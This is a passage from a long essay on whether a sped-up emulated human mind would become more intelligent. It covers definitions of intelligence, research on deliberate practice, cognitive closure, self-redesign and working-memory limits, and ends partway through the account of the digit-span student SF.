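The supplement then argues that a mind far ahead of humans on only one or two dimensions "may suffice for a decisive advantage", before anyone improves the quality of its thinking. Its example is the Spanish conquistadors, who had much the same brains as the people they conquered. But the Spaniards did not think faster either. They had ships, steel and gunpowder that generations of other people had developed, and they benefited from smallpox and local allies. The example therefore supports the value of accumulated learning better than the value of speed. Either way, it is about power over others, which someone can gain without thinking any better in a given hour.

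### Whether this is knowledge or intelligence

A sceptic could accept that the emulated person would be formidable in year 500 but say that they had become more learned, not more intelligent. A definition by the AI researcher François Chollet makes this objection precise. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew, how much practice it had, and how far the tasks differ from those it has met before. If two learners start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks they could not have anticipated, the one who ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. Chollet describes skill itself as "merely the output of the process of intelligence".

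Chollet controls for knowledge and practice because unlimited amounts of either can produce high performance in a system that cannot cope with anything new. People often judge intelligence by the same principle. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) notes that people are more likely to call a child gifted for learning fast than for knowing many facts.

Suppose the emulated person begins with only English and would need 1,000 hours to learn to read a Romanian newspaper. By year 100 they know Latin, French and Italian, and need only 200 hours. In sense (b) they have become smarter at learning Romanian, since they now learn it five times as fast. By Chollet's definition they may not have become more intelligent at all, because they already knew much of Romanian from the other three languages.

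Chollet would prefer tests that require only the knowledge some psychologists think humans are born with, such as the idea that objects persist, a sense of small numbers, and simple geometry. He rules out language, and games like chess that someone may have trained for. On such a test, a person might do no better in year 500 than on the first day. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of artificial general intelligence, warns that Chollet's approach may be too narrow and could end up measuring an aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle.

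Chollet's account is less clear about learned ways of learning. He separates knowledge about the world, which a fair test must control for, from the strategies a mind uses to turn experience into skill. These strategies, he writes, "are intelligence". He has inborn strategies in mind, but people also learn strategies, and the habits of thought that help with unfamiliar subjects seem to be among them. If learned strategies count, centuries of study could raise intelligence even by his definition. He concedes in a footnote that the line between knowledge and strategies is partly subjective, because knowledge itself makes new skills easier to acquire. *On the universal definition of intelligence* quotes an older definition, by the psychologist Herbert Woodrow, of intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity". That definition doesn't rule out a person acquiring more of this capacity too.

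Chollet does not claim that his definition of intelligence is the only correct one, and *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, casts doubt on the idea that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning. The objection therefore does not refute sense (b), which concerns only whether the person would do better in an hour than before, whatever the reason.

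### How much practice explains

Practice might also take people less far than the argument assumes, though a 1993 study of violinists at a music academy, by the psychologist Anders Ericsson and two colleagues, offers the argument some support. By the age of 20, the best violinists had practised for more than 10,000 hours on average, the good ones for about 7,800 and the least accomplished for about 4,600. Ericsson concluded that deliberate practice, meaning structured work aimed at improving performance, largely explains the differences between experts and other adults, without any need to invoke scarce inborn talent. If he was right, an ordinary person with enough time could become an expert at almost anything.

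Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions*, tested this claim by combining 88 studies of 11,135 people that measured hours of practice and level of performance. Practice explained 14 per cent of the differences in performance overall, and almost none in the professions. The share explained is the square of the correlation between practice and performance. These figures, like those in the table, include a later correction of a percentage point or two, which Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020) report in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*

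Ericsson replied that the meta-analysis had measured something other than deliberate practice. Ericsson (2020), in *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, complains that its definition was broad enough to include attending lectures and students' private study. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, reviewed the 157 results in the meta-analysis and kept only the 14 that had a reliable measure of superior performance and involved practice done alone or under individual supervision to improve that performance.

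| Field | Share of differences explained, all results | Share explained, stricter criteria | Results meeting stricter criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 24% | 25% | 5 |
| Music | 23% | 50% | 3 |
| Sports | 20% | 34% | 5 |
| Education | 5% | 10% | 1 |
| Professions | 1% | no data | 0 |
| Overall | 14% | 29% | 14 |

Ericsson and Harwell then corrected for measurement error, since few people accurately remember how much they practised 15 years ago. They assumed a reliability of 0.6 for the practice estimates and 0.8 for the performance measures, where 1 would mean no error:

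0.54² ÷ (0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.61

This raises the share from 29 to 61 per cent, but the result depends heavily on the 0.6. With 0.8, which Hambrick and his colleagues had used for practice in earlier work on chess and music, the share would be 46 per cent.

Hambrick and colleagues also accuse Ericsson of changing his criteria for deliberate practice. In an earlier commentary he had rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including several of his own that he had previously cited as evidence for deliberate practice. He argued that a teacher must design the practice, but *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, which revisits the violinists, found that no earlier study, including Ericsson's own, had counted only teacher-designed practice.

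The dispute matters less for the emulated person than it seems to, because every figure in the table concerns differences between people. If a hundred beginners each practised the piano for exactly 5,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences in how well they then played, but it would explain why they could play at all. Hambrick and colleagues regard it as uncontroversial that training can massively improve one person's performance.

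The differences do affect how long the improvement takes. Among members of a Buenos Aires chess club, the practice needed to reach master level ranged from 3,016 to 23,608 hours. At four hours a day, that is about two years for the quickest and 16 for the slowest. Sixteen years is a large part of a human career but very little of a thousand years, so a slow learner with enough time could catch up. However, the range covers only players who became masters, so it does not show whether the others would have reached that level with another 50,000 hours.

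The evidence is also thinnest for the professions, the category most relevant to an emulated scholar. The 1 per cent figure comes from only seven results, with 321 people, and none of those results met Ericsson's criteria. Macnamara and her colleagues found that practice explained 24 per cent of the differences in performance in predictable activities such as running, but only 4 per cent in unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in flight, and research is more like the unpredictable ones.

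A comparison of pianists gives more direct evidence that extra practice may not raise ability. Ericsson and Harwell describe a group of expert pianists aged 52 to 68 who had practised alone for an average of 57,739 hours, compared with 17,927 for young experts. The older pianists played no better. Ageing may have hidden some improvement, and an emulated person would not age. But Ericsson and Harwell attribute the lack of improvement to the kind of practice. After leaving the academy, the older pianists no longer had teachers pushing them to improve, and they mostly practised to maintain their skills.

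An emulated person who had learned everything their teachers knew would be in a similar position, with nobody ahead of them to set the next task. They might manage on their own, because in the 14 results that Ericsson and Harwell kept, self-directed practice predicted performance almost as well as practice under a teacher. But beginners do worse alone. When researchers filmed children aged seven to nine practising, the children played their pieces through a few times without recognising their mistakes. An emulated person moving into a new subject would in some ways be a beginner again, and might have the same difficulty.

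The older pianists also had to practise for 10 to 15 hours a week to match the young ones. If every skill at that level needed ten hours a week, a person awake for 112 hours a week could maintain eleven, one fewer than Branwen's dozen, and would have almost no time left to learn anything new. Knowledge of a subject probably needs less upkeep than piano technique, and part of the pianists' practice must have gone into offsetting age. But running the emulation faster would not reduce the upkeep, because the person would forget faster too.

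## The argument that speed cannot lift the limits of a mind's design

Some writers think that the basic design of the human brain, which an emulated person would share, sets limits that no amount of study can lift. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living.

### A thousand years of a dog's life

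Vinge was arguing that people could not safely keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being shut in at home, with only a thin data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Given years of their own time, he wrote, they would find a way out. He called this fast thinking weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity meant a mind that differed from ours in more than speed, though he could not describe such a mind exactly. He asked readers to picture a dog's mind sped up enormously, and wondered whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would ever amount to a human insight.

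Vinge plainly expected that a sped-up dog mind would not gain human insight, and it is hard to disagree. A dog that lived for a thousand years would learn many smells and hiding places but would never wonder whether there are infinitely many prime numbers. The twenty poodles that Bostrom proposed training to carry out a program are not a counterexample, because any insight would belong to the program rather than to the poodles.

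Extra time isn't enough to lift the limits of a dog's mind, but it doesn't follow that the same is true of a human's. A dog has no language to state a thought in and no writing to store it in, so it loses whatever it can't keep in its head. A person in a simulated study could write down half an argument and pick it up a year later from the same line. Over a thousand years, a person can build on earlier work in this way, which a dog cannot do.

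What the dog analogy proves therefore depends on why the dog fails. Perhaps language and the ability to build on recorded thoughts form a single threshold, and any mind past it can keep advancing indefinitely. Or perhaps there are many thresholds, and humans have crossed a few more of them than dogs have. In *The end of science?* (2020), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Michael Vlerick and the physicist Taner Edis lean towards the single threshold. They suggest that other animals may resemble an adding machine, which has rigid limits, while humans may resemble a universal computer, which fails only at tasks that need infinite resources.

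Another analogy draws partly on history. In it, alien anthropologists visit the earth 40,000 years ago and report that the natives evolved among slow, middle-sized objects in weak gravity, and so will never understand curved space-time or quantum mechanics unless their biology changes. The report would have been wrong, since human biology has not changed significantly and physicists now use both theories every day. Dogs, by contrast, have lived in human houses for thousands of years, surrounded by speech and writing, and have learned neither to speak nor to write.

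A human mind emulated at 10,000 times normal speed would experience 40,000 years in four calendar years. But progress from stone tools to quantum mechanics took billions of people, some of them very unusual, and the emulation is one person. Still, that history shows that a mind's failure to understand something, even over a very long time, is poor evidence that its design makes understanding impossible.

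### The repeating tape loop

Vinge also doubted that a mind of fixed capacity could make use of endless time. After a few thousand years, he wrote, it "would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person". At a million times human speed, a few thousand years pass in a day or two of calendar time. (Elsewhere in the essay he gives a fast mind a few weeks of outside time before it burns out, which at that speed would be tens of thousands of years, so his figures are loose.)

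He can't have meant that the brain would return to exactly the same state, because it has far too many possible states. The more plausible worry is memory. Suppose, for illustration, that a person can retain about 200 years of experience. In year 3,000 they would have forgotten nearly everything before year 2,800, and might take up a question they had already tried twice and dropped both times for the same reason. A diary would help, but if each year's entries took a day to read, reading them all in year 3,000 would take more than eight years. The person could write summaries, and then summaries of the summaries, but would lose some detail each time.

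Vinge concluded that to live indefinitely "the mind itself must grow". Fixed capacity does limit how much a person can hold in their head at once, but someone who repeated the same loop every few centuries might still be a formidable thinker each time. The tape loop is a reason to expect the gains from learning to level off. We can't tell from it whether they would do so above or below what a better-designed mind could reach.

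### Operations that time cannot supply

Vinge's remarks both rest on the claim that extra time lets a mind do more with the operations in its design but adds no new ones. A very simple mind might hold one number and be able only to add two or four to it. Starting from zero, it can reach any positive even number, and the longer it runs, the larger the numbers it reaches, but it will never reach seven. If it could also add three, it could reach every whole number from two upwards. If it could add six instead, it would only become faster, since it could already add six by adding two three times.

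Write *O* for the operations a mind has and *R*(*n*) for everything it can reach in *n* steps. Then

*R*(1) ⊆ *R*(2) ⊆ *R*(3) ⊆ … ⊆ *R*(∞)

where *R*(∞) is everything the mind could reach with no limit on the number of steps, and depends only on *O* and on where the mind starts. Speed buys more steps, so it can move a mind along this series but never beyond the end of it. Learning doesn't get beyond it either, because the learner has to build each new shortcut out of operations they already had. None of this is in dispute. The dispute is about how large *R*(∞) is for a human being. Perhaps people are like the mind that can add two and three, and can get everywhere that matters. If they are like the mind that can add only two and four, they are missing half the numbers and have no reason to suspect it, because every number they have ever met is even.

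Comparisons between people are better evidence here than comparisons with dogs, since all the people compared have language, writing and schooling. *Superintelligence 5* reports that Bostrom uses the difference between humans with and without certain cognitive capabilities to convey what a quality superintelligence would be like. People with congenital amusia, for example, cannot recognise tunes, although their hearing and general intelligence are normal. In 500 subjective years such a person could learn to read scores, name every change of key and predict which passages will move an audience, but would probably still not hear the melody.

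Bostrom's 1998 paper notes that people who lose the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, can no longer learn new facts. Over a thousand years, an emulation of such a person might pick up some manual skills, but it would otherwise know little more than it did on the first day.

People with amusia lack a particular piece of mental machinery, and running the rest of the brain for longer does not supply it. The same might be true of abilities that no human has ever had. In that case everyone lacks the machinery, and no one can tell us what we are missing.

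However, brains can sometimes develop abilities they lack. Bostrom cites experiments that rerouted visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, which then became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. He takes this as evidence that the human cortex starts out as a fairly flexible, general-purpose mechanism. If so, practice might create abilities that genes did not specify. But these brains were young when they adapted, and Bostrom adds that no other area can take over from the hippocampus. An emulated adult would start with an adult brain's flexibility, and running it faster would not make it as flexible as a child's.

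Hutter also remarks that humans are cleverer than dogs without being faster, though he admits that he cannot pinpoint what makes the difference. His more exact example is the anytime algorithm, a type of program common in AI that can give an answer whenever someone stops it and gives better answers the longer it runs. Some of these algorithms eventually find the best possible answer to simple, well-defined problems, usually of search or planning, but Hutter observes that such algorithms level off short of it on more realistic problems, which usually involve learning. He does know of one design, a theoretical agent called AIXI, that would make the best decision in any situation, but it needs infinite computing power. How much a mind gains by running longer thus depends on what kind of mind it is, and people have to study the human mind to find out how much it would gain.

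### Thoughts that a mind cannot have

Some philosophers believe that the missing operations include whole concepts. In 1983 Jerry Fodor argued that every mind is epistemically bounded, meaning that its structure restricts in important ways what it can believe. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, lays out the steps of the argument: human minds have some built-in structure, as anything with beliefs must; that structure restricts the thoughts they can have; therefore there are important truths that no human can think.

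Fodor had a further reason for expecting limits. He held that all basic concepts are inborn, even the concept of a proton, and that people form other concepts only by combining them. Basic concepts would then be like the operations of adding two and adding four, which never produce an odd number from an even one. Nothing guarantees that the inborn concepts can be combined into those that a true physics requires, and if they cannot, no amount of study will produce the missing concepts.

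*Epistemic boundedness* (1993) describes syntactic, abductive and implementational limits that minds may have besides missing concepts. Roughly, a mind might have all the concepts a theory needs but be unable to combine them in the right form, or it might never think of the theory as a guess worth testing, or it might lack the memory or time to work the theory out. Speed directly addresses only the shortage of time, though centuries of guessing might also produce a hypothesis that someone with an ordinary lifespan would miss.

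Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), introduced the related term cognitive closure. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot be extended to grasp it. A monkey may be able to grasp things a rat cannot, and humans may be able to grasp things a monkey cannot, such as the idea of an electron. This definition does not depend on how fast a mind works, since a monkey with a million years to think would still form concepts the way monkeys do.

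McGinn describes an imaginary mind in which every idea is a copy of something the mind has perceived. He calls it Humean, after the philosopher David Hume, who thought that human minds work like this. A Humean mind could not form the idea of an atom, so it could never explain anything whose explanation requires atoms. It could notice that ice melts and wonder why, but it could never work out the answer. Running it faster would give it more time to think about the question without giving it the idea of an atom.

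McGinn's own candidate for such a problem is how the brain produces consciousness. He has no doubt that some natural property of the brain explains it, but he thinks humans cannot conceive of that property. Looking inward acquaints us with our experiences without showing how they depend on the brain. He also argues from bats, which navigate by echolocation. In his view, people can form the concept of an experience only if they have experiences of that type, so a man born blind cannot grasp what it is to see red, and no human can grasp what echolocation is like for a bat. A correct theory of how brains give rise to experience would, when applied to a bat's brain, explain the bat's experiences, and McGinn thinks that anyone who understood the explanation would have to grasp those experiences too. Since no human can, it seems that no human could understand the theory.

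The weak point is the step from understanding the explanation to grasping the experience. A person with amusia might understand why a tune moves other people without hearing it as they do. McGinn would reply that a full theory of consciousness must go deeper than that, but nobody has such a theory, so it is hard to say what understanding it would involve.

In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, a review of McGinn for the London Review of Books, Fodor sums up McGinn's view that we are either not smart enough for the problem or, which may come to the same thing, "smart in the wrong way". The difference matters for a sped-up emulation. If people fail only because the problem takes longer than a lifetime, the emulation might solve it, but if they are smart in the wrong way, extra centuries will not help.

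### Minds with tools and colleagues

Vlerick accepts that biology restricts human thought, but denies that this puts any part of the world out of reach. His first reason is that the same thing can usually be represented in more than one way. One creature might pick out a point in space by its coordinates. Another might divide space into frames, then divide the right frame into smaller frames, until it reached the same point. Even if the second creature could never understand coordinates, it could locate every point as precisely as the first. Alien scientists may likewise have theories that no human could follow, while humans describe the same facts in some other way. Fodor's argument therefore shows at most that some thoughts are closed to us, and other thoughts may capture the same facts.

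Vlerick's other reason is that people use tools to think. McGinn had compared human mental skills with physical ones and remarked that people shouldn't even try to fly. Vlerick replies that people fly in aeroplanes. Measuring a crane operator's muscles would not show how much the crane can lift, and a ten-year-old with pencil and paper can solve problems that would defeat an adult without them.

McGinn could answer that some problems call for a different way of thinking, and that tools only add power. Vlerick responds that tools change how people think. Immanuel Kant believed that the human mind could conceive of space and time only as absolute and independent of each other. Mathematics and the instruments of physics helped Einstein drop that idea. Vlerick objects in a similar way to McGinn's later conjecture that humans understand things only by breaking them into basic elements and finding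 the rules by which they combine. Statistical sciences such as epidemiology do not seem to work that way even now, and nobody knows what tools people will have in the future.

McGinn also relies on how baffling the problem of consciousness feels. Vlerick and Boudry (2017) argue in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* that he confuses two senses of "understand", having a true theory and grasping a theory intuitively. We can grasp Ptolemy's astronomy perfectly, although it is false that the sun goes round the earth, and we can have a true theory without grasping it intuitively. Boudry and colleagues give the example of the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Mathematicians can work out how many edges and corners it has and prove facts about its symmetries, but it is doubtful whether any of them can picture one.

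This complicates sense (c) of "smarter". An emulated person might eventually find the same theory as a better-designed mind and use it to make correct predictions, yet never see why it is true in the way the other mind does. More time would probably narrow the gap. Boudry and colleagues describe how beginners in quantum mechanics have to trust the calculation, while experts often sense that a result is wrong before they can say why. Physicists develop this sense partly through comparisons, which can build on one another. Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system. The solar system had once seemed bizarre too, and Newton had explained it by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountain top.

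For these reasons Boudry and colleagues expect any limit on human understanding to be like a swamp, in which each step takes more effort than the last, rather than a wall. Extra time would then help, but perhaps not much. A thousandfold increase in thinking time would allow only three more advances if each took ten times as long as the one before, and ten more if each took twice as long.

The defence of human reach also applies less well to one sped-up person than to humanity. Boudry and colleagues stress that science is collaborative, and that probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, though the scientific community does. The emulated person would find it hard to collaborate like this. At a speed-up factor of 1,000, an answer that arrived the next day would take 2.7 subjective years. Copies of the person could answer at once and each master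 a different field, but they would all share the original's design, so they would also lack any basic ability the original lacked.

A dog gains nothing from a blackboard because it lacks the abilities needed to use one. Humans may likewise be unable to use some tools, such as a notation whose readers must take in a hundred symbols at a glance. A computer could read the notation for them, but if it did all the work, they would be left with an answer they did not understand.

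Vlerick concedes that parts of the world may be beyond our understanding, and denies only that this follows from our minds having a biological structure. Boudry and colleagues go further and ask anyone who declares a problem insoluble to show that no possible combination of aids, including ones not yet invented, would bring us any closer to a solution. They also point out that McGinn has to know a lot about consciousness to be sure that we will never understand it. These are good reasons to reject a confident claim that humans cannot understand something, but they are not evidence that humans can. Nobody knows enough about future tools to demonstrate that either.

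### Redesigning oneself

A sped-up person who did run into a limit might try to remove it by spending the extra centuries changing their own brain. Anything they then achieved with the new mind would be within what Bostrom calls their indirect reach. For example, if a fast human mind spent 5,000 subjective years on brain science and built a better mind that solved a problem, the solution would be within the fast mind's indirect reach but not its direct reach.

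Bostrom had already considered this route in the 2005 postscript to his 1998 paper. He wrote that once a fast emulation existed, it might be possible to enhance its architecture and so create a strong superintelligence that was "functionally superior to human intelligence" as well as faster.

People differ from Vinge's dog in their indirect reach. A dog sped up a million times would have almost none, because it would never study neuroscience. Humans might have limits as firm as a dog's and still know enough to build something without them.

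However, editing a brain takes far more knowledge than copying one. Much of the appeal of emulation is that engineers could reproduce a brain without fully understanding it. Similarly, someone can photocopy a page in a language they can't read, but they would have to learn the language to improve the text.

Anyone editing a mind would need to know what makes one mind better than another. More brain tissue is not enough, since Bostrom notes that whales and dolphins have much bigger cortices than humans but no human-level abstract understanding. He suspects that the human advantage came from relatively simple changes to a few basic parameters, because our ancestors pulled ahead of other animals too quickly for evolution to have built in much detail. If so, an editor might be able to push the same parameters further. But Bostrom also considers the possibility that each mental function depends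 on its own hopelessly complicated inborn structure, in which case every improvement might require its own research project.

The editor would also need to know the brain's learning rules and how they shape the network as a person grows up. Bostrom thought there might be only two or three such rules, and in the 1998 paper he guessed that neuroscientists would know enough about these principles in around fifteen years. Almost three decades later, most models of whole brains still cannot learn at all.

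New parts would also have to work with the old ones. Bostrom points out that one artificial mind might acquire another's skill by copying its connection strengths, but that combining the best parts of several minds depends on how many standard modules they share. Human brains probably share too few. Each wires itself through its own history, so a block of neurons from a great mathematician would send signals that the rest of someone else's brain had never learned to use. Vinge expected similar trouble with implants. He thought that pushing a dense grid of receivers into a finished brain would not work, and he saw more promise in experiments that gave animal embryos access to simulated neural structures while their brains were still forming. An emulated adult might likewise have to grow into new circuits over many years, as a child does.

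The emulated person would at least be well placed to experiment, because their brain would be a file they could copy, alter and run. If it took one subjective year to tell whether an altered copy thought better, then at a speed-up factor of 1,000 each trial would last under nine hours of calendar time, and a thousand trials in a row would take a year. But each failure would be a damaged person, so a decent researcher might refuse to go on.

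Martin Rees, the astrophysicist whom Deutsch criticised, suspects that brains may be among the first things to defeat our understanding. Scientific American quotes his suggestion that complex systems, whether brains or machines, may never know everything about themselves. But someone editing a mind may not need to know everything about it. Natural selection improved brains for hundreds of millions of years without any understanding involved. A person could imitate it by making small random changes to copies of a mind and keeping those that did better on problems with checkable answers. This method would be slow, and horrible for the copies, but a limit on human insight would not rule it out.

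If the redesign succeeded, the gain would come from the new design, not from speed. In the equation for a brain's next state, *s*′ = *F*(*s*, *x*), a faster computer does not change *F*, and study changes *s* only in ways that *F* already allows. Rewiring the emulation either puts it into a state that *F* would never have produced or replaces *F* itself. By McGinn's reasoning, a person who gave themselves a bat's sonar might grasp what echolocation is like, but only by ceasing to have the type of mind that could not grasp it.

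A redesigned mind might not even be the same person. Vinge imagines a mind that has grown for ages looking back at its beginnings, and asks "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?" But if the changes were small and gradual, the person could reasonably say they had become smarter, just as adults can say they are smarter than they were as children, even though their brains have changed. Redesign could then make an emulated person smarter in senses (b) and (c), even if speed alone could not.

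One could separate the effect of extra time from the effect of redesign by running two copies of a mind from the same starting state at the same speed. One copy may edit its own brain, while the other gets only a library and unlimited paper. Suppose the first finds a deep new theory in year 3,000. If the second finds it in year 9,000, the redesign only saved time. If the second still hasn't found it after a million years, the redesign probably supplied something that time could not. The redesign also doesn't require a fast mind, since a long succession of ordinary neuroscientists could do it over 3,000 calendar years, and nobody would conclude that they had become cleverer.

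## Whether practice or speed gets round a small working memory

An emulated person who doesn't edit their own brain keeps the working memory they started with. Psychologists can measure its limit, so it is a good test of whether extra time can make up for a fixed design. The evidence is mixed. People fail at reasoning problems with surprisingly few interacting parts, yet an ordinary student trained himself to remember more than ten times as many digits as he could at the start.

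### How much a mind can hold at once

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller estimated that people can remember about seven chunks at a time. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed a wide range of later evidence and put the limit at three to five. Part of the difference comes from how psychologists measure capacity. A person's span is the length of list they can repeat correctly half the time, but Chase and Ericsson (1980) point out in *Skilled Memory* that the number they can hold almost every time is closer to three or four. People also group items into chunks, sometimes without noticing, which makes their capacity look larger than it is.

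Working memory capacity also depends on the material. Uittenhove and Vergauwe (2019), in *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, cite studies in which people could hold about eight digits or six words, but only four or five colours and one or two shaded cubes. Researchers still dispute the exact number. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, ran five experiments to compare Cowan's estimate of four with a rival estimate of seven. In three of them, people saw the material either briefly or for longer. After allowing for the extra glances a longer look permits, the researchers estimated the same capacity in both conditions.

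Holding items in mind is easier than working out how they affect one another. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, therefore measure the limit by how many related variables a person can consider together. In their example of choosing a restaurant, two variables are related if the choice depends only on how much money someone has. There are three if the importance of the occasion changes how much the money matters, and four if hunger changes the effect of both.

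*How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker, McCredden and colleagues, 2005) reports a test of this limit on 30 academics and graduate students in psychology and computer science. Each problem showed a bar chart of invented results on an everyday topic, with an incomplete description that the participant had to complete to match the chart. All the participants had experience of reading this kind of data.

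Suppose the chart shows that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones. If the preference is stronger for chocolate cake than for carrot cake, that is a two-way interaction. If this difference between chocolate and carrot is larger for iced cakes than for plain ones, that is a three-way interaction, and so on. Nobody can describe such a pattern one variable at a time, because each variable changes the effect of the others. The researchers matched the amount of text and the number of bars so that harder problems did not simply contain more to read. For example, they compared one three-way problem, which had eight bars, with two two-way problems, which had four bars each.

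Accuracy and speed both fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions people did no better than chance. Confidence also fell as the problems became more complex, according to the university's announcement, *How much information is too much information?* (2005). On the four-way problems, participants made remarks such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back".

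These results fit an earlier survey in which Halford and colleagues asked staff and graduate students for the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence. Ten said two-way, 14 said three-way and six said four-way. The 1998 article also counts the outcome (here, how much people like the cake) as a variable, so a three-way interaction relates four variables and a four-way interaction relates five. The limit is therefore near four on either count, and performance gets worse around it before collapsing.

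Halford concluded more boldly in the announcement that people could not understand a world with five dimensions. But the experiment tested how much people can take in at once. They may understand much more by considering things one at a time, as mathematicians do with the tesseract.

### Why a faster clock leaves the limit alone

One explanation of the limit makes it seem that a faster brain might escape it. Barrouillet and Camos (2012), in *As Time Goes By*, ask readers to subtract 8,866 from 8,867, which is easy, and then to add the two numbers without a pen. The addition is much harder because the partial results fade. In their model, attention can do only one thing at a time. Memories fade while attention is busy with a calculation, and attention can refresh them only when it is free. The amount a person can hold therefore depends on the cognitive load, which is the share of time that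 the other task occupies:

load = (number of steps × time each step takes) ÷ total time

In one experiment, people had to remember a series of letters. After each letter they read 4, 8 or 12 digits aloud within 6, 8 or 10 seconds, so the pace ranged from 0.4 to 2 digits a second. The number of letters they could remember fell linearly as the pace rose. Later experiments confirmed the prediction that adding more digits at the same pace would make no difference, because the digits would still take up the same share of the time.

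If a computer runs the whole brain 1,000 times faster, every process in it takes a thousandth of the time. The numerator and denominator of the fraction shrink equally, so the load does not change. As an invented example, suppose an item disappears two seconds after the mind last attended to it, and refreshing an item takes half a second. A mind with nothing else to do can then hold 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 items. The table shows what happens when different parts of that mind run ten times faster.

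| What runs ten times faster | Time to fade | Time to refresh one item | Items kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 s | 0.5 s | 4 |
| Everything | 0.2 s | 0.05 s | 4 |
| Only refreshing | 2 s | 0.05 s | 40 |
| Only fading | 0.2 s | 0.5 s | 1 |

An emulated person belongs in the second row. An engineer might move them to the third row by speeding up the refreshing and not the fading, but that would change the mind's design.

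A memory test given from outside could overstate an emulation's working memory. If a tester at ordinary speed read random digits, one a second, to an emulation running 1,000 times faster, the emulated person would have nearly 17 minutes of subjective time to memorise each digit, and the tester would measure a very long digit span. If a tester running at the same speed as the emulation read one digit per subjective second, the same person would probably manage the usual seven.

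Extra time does help when someone else sets the pace. Barrouillet and Camos describe a study of children aged 8 and 11 who had to remember letters while adding one to each of a series of digits. The older children remembered more, partly because they added faster. When the researchers had the older children add two instead, which took them about as long as adding one took the younger children, the gap narrowed. When the researchers also gave the younger children more free time after each sum, the gap disappeared. But an emulated person working alone would already set their own pace, as any scholar does, and would still run into the limit of working memory.

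Some psychologists tie the limit more directly to time. Uittenhove and Vergauwe describe an old finding that people need about 33 milliseconds to check each digit they are remembering and can hold 7.7 digits, while for nonsense syllables the figures are 73 milliseconds and 3.4. In both cases, checking every item takes about a quarter of a second, as though people could hold only as many items as they can check in that time. In a related theory about brain rhythms, each memory takes up one cycle of a fast rhythm, and a person can hold as many memories as there are fast cycles in one slow cycle. With 40 fast cycles and five slow ones per second, that makes eight. At 1,000 times the speed, there would be 40,000 fast cycles and 5,000 slow ones per second, so the person could still hold only eight memories.

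The evidence for such a law is mixed. People check letters and words about as fast as digits, but remember fewer of them. Uittenhove and Vergauwe tested six kinds of verbal and visual material and found no single law that covered them all, but they could not draw firm conclusions because many participants answered faster, not slower, as the lists grew longer.

Other explanations of the limit do not depend on time. Cowan suggests that attention itself can hold only so many items, and that fading affects only the stores that supplement it. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, asked people to remember lists of words and then tested them on one word chosen at random. As the lists grew longer, people made more mistakes, but they mostly chose another word from the same list rather than a word that had not been on it. Oberauer concludes that people run short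 of bindings, the temporary links between each item and its place. This fits Halford's results, since understanding a relation also means keeping track of which thing plays which part. If Oberauer is right, even the selective speed-up in the table's third row might not help much. An exact emulation would reproduce the cause of the limit, whatever it is.

### Faster reactions and test scores

People with quick reactions tend to score higher on intelligence tests, and some psychologists think that speed of thought is part of what makes them intelligent. If so, speeding up a brain might make it more intelligent. Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *Faster, but not smarter* by using nicotine patches to speed people up. Each of the 47 participants took part both on nicotine and on a placebo, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which was which.

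Nicotine shortened reaction times when people searched a short list in memory, and it made a brain response to the stimulus occur earlier. Intelligence test scores did not change significantly. Schubert and colleagues suggest that some structural feature of the brain makes people both quick and intelligent, so speed alone does not produce intelligence. Running a brain on faster hardware would not add that feature.

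The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The difference in test scores was fairly close to statistical significance (p = 0.078, against the usual threshold of 0.05), and its estimated size, 0.05, was not far below the 0.08 for reaction times. A study of 47 people could easily miss a modest effect. But a wider review, *Meta-analysis of the acute effects of nicotine and smoking on human performance*, shows a similar pattern for working memory. People responded faster, with no significant improvement in accuracy listed. Accuracy did improve in some tests of attention and of short-term memory for events.

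Nicotine also speeds up some processes slightly and leaves others unchanged, whereas an emulation would speed up all of them equally. The experiment therefore provides little direct evidence about emulation, though it weakens one reason for expecting a faster brain to be a better one.

### The student who remembered 79 digits

The best evidence that time can get round the limit comes from an undergraduate known as SF, whose memory and intelligence were average for a student. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) reports that his digit span rose from seven to 79 after more than 230 hours of practice. In each session an experimenter read him random digits at one a second, and he repeated them in order. If he got the list right, the next one was a digit longer, and if not, a digit shorter.

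On the fourth day SF said he had reached his limit, but on the fifth his span jumped. He was a very good long-distance runner and had started to treat groups of digits as running times. For example, he remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, near the world record for the mile. Later he used ages for groups that could not be times, so 893 became a very old man, aged 89.3.

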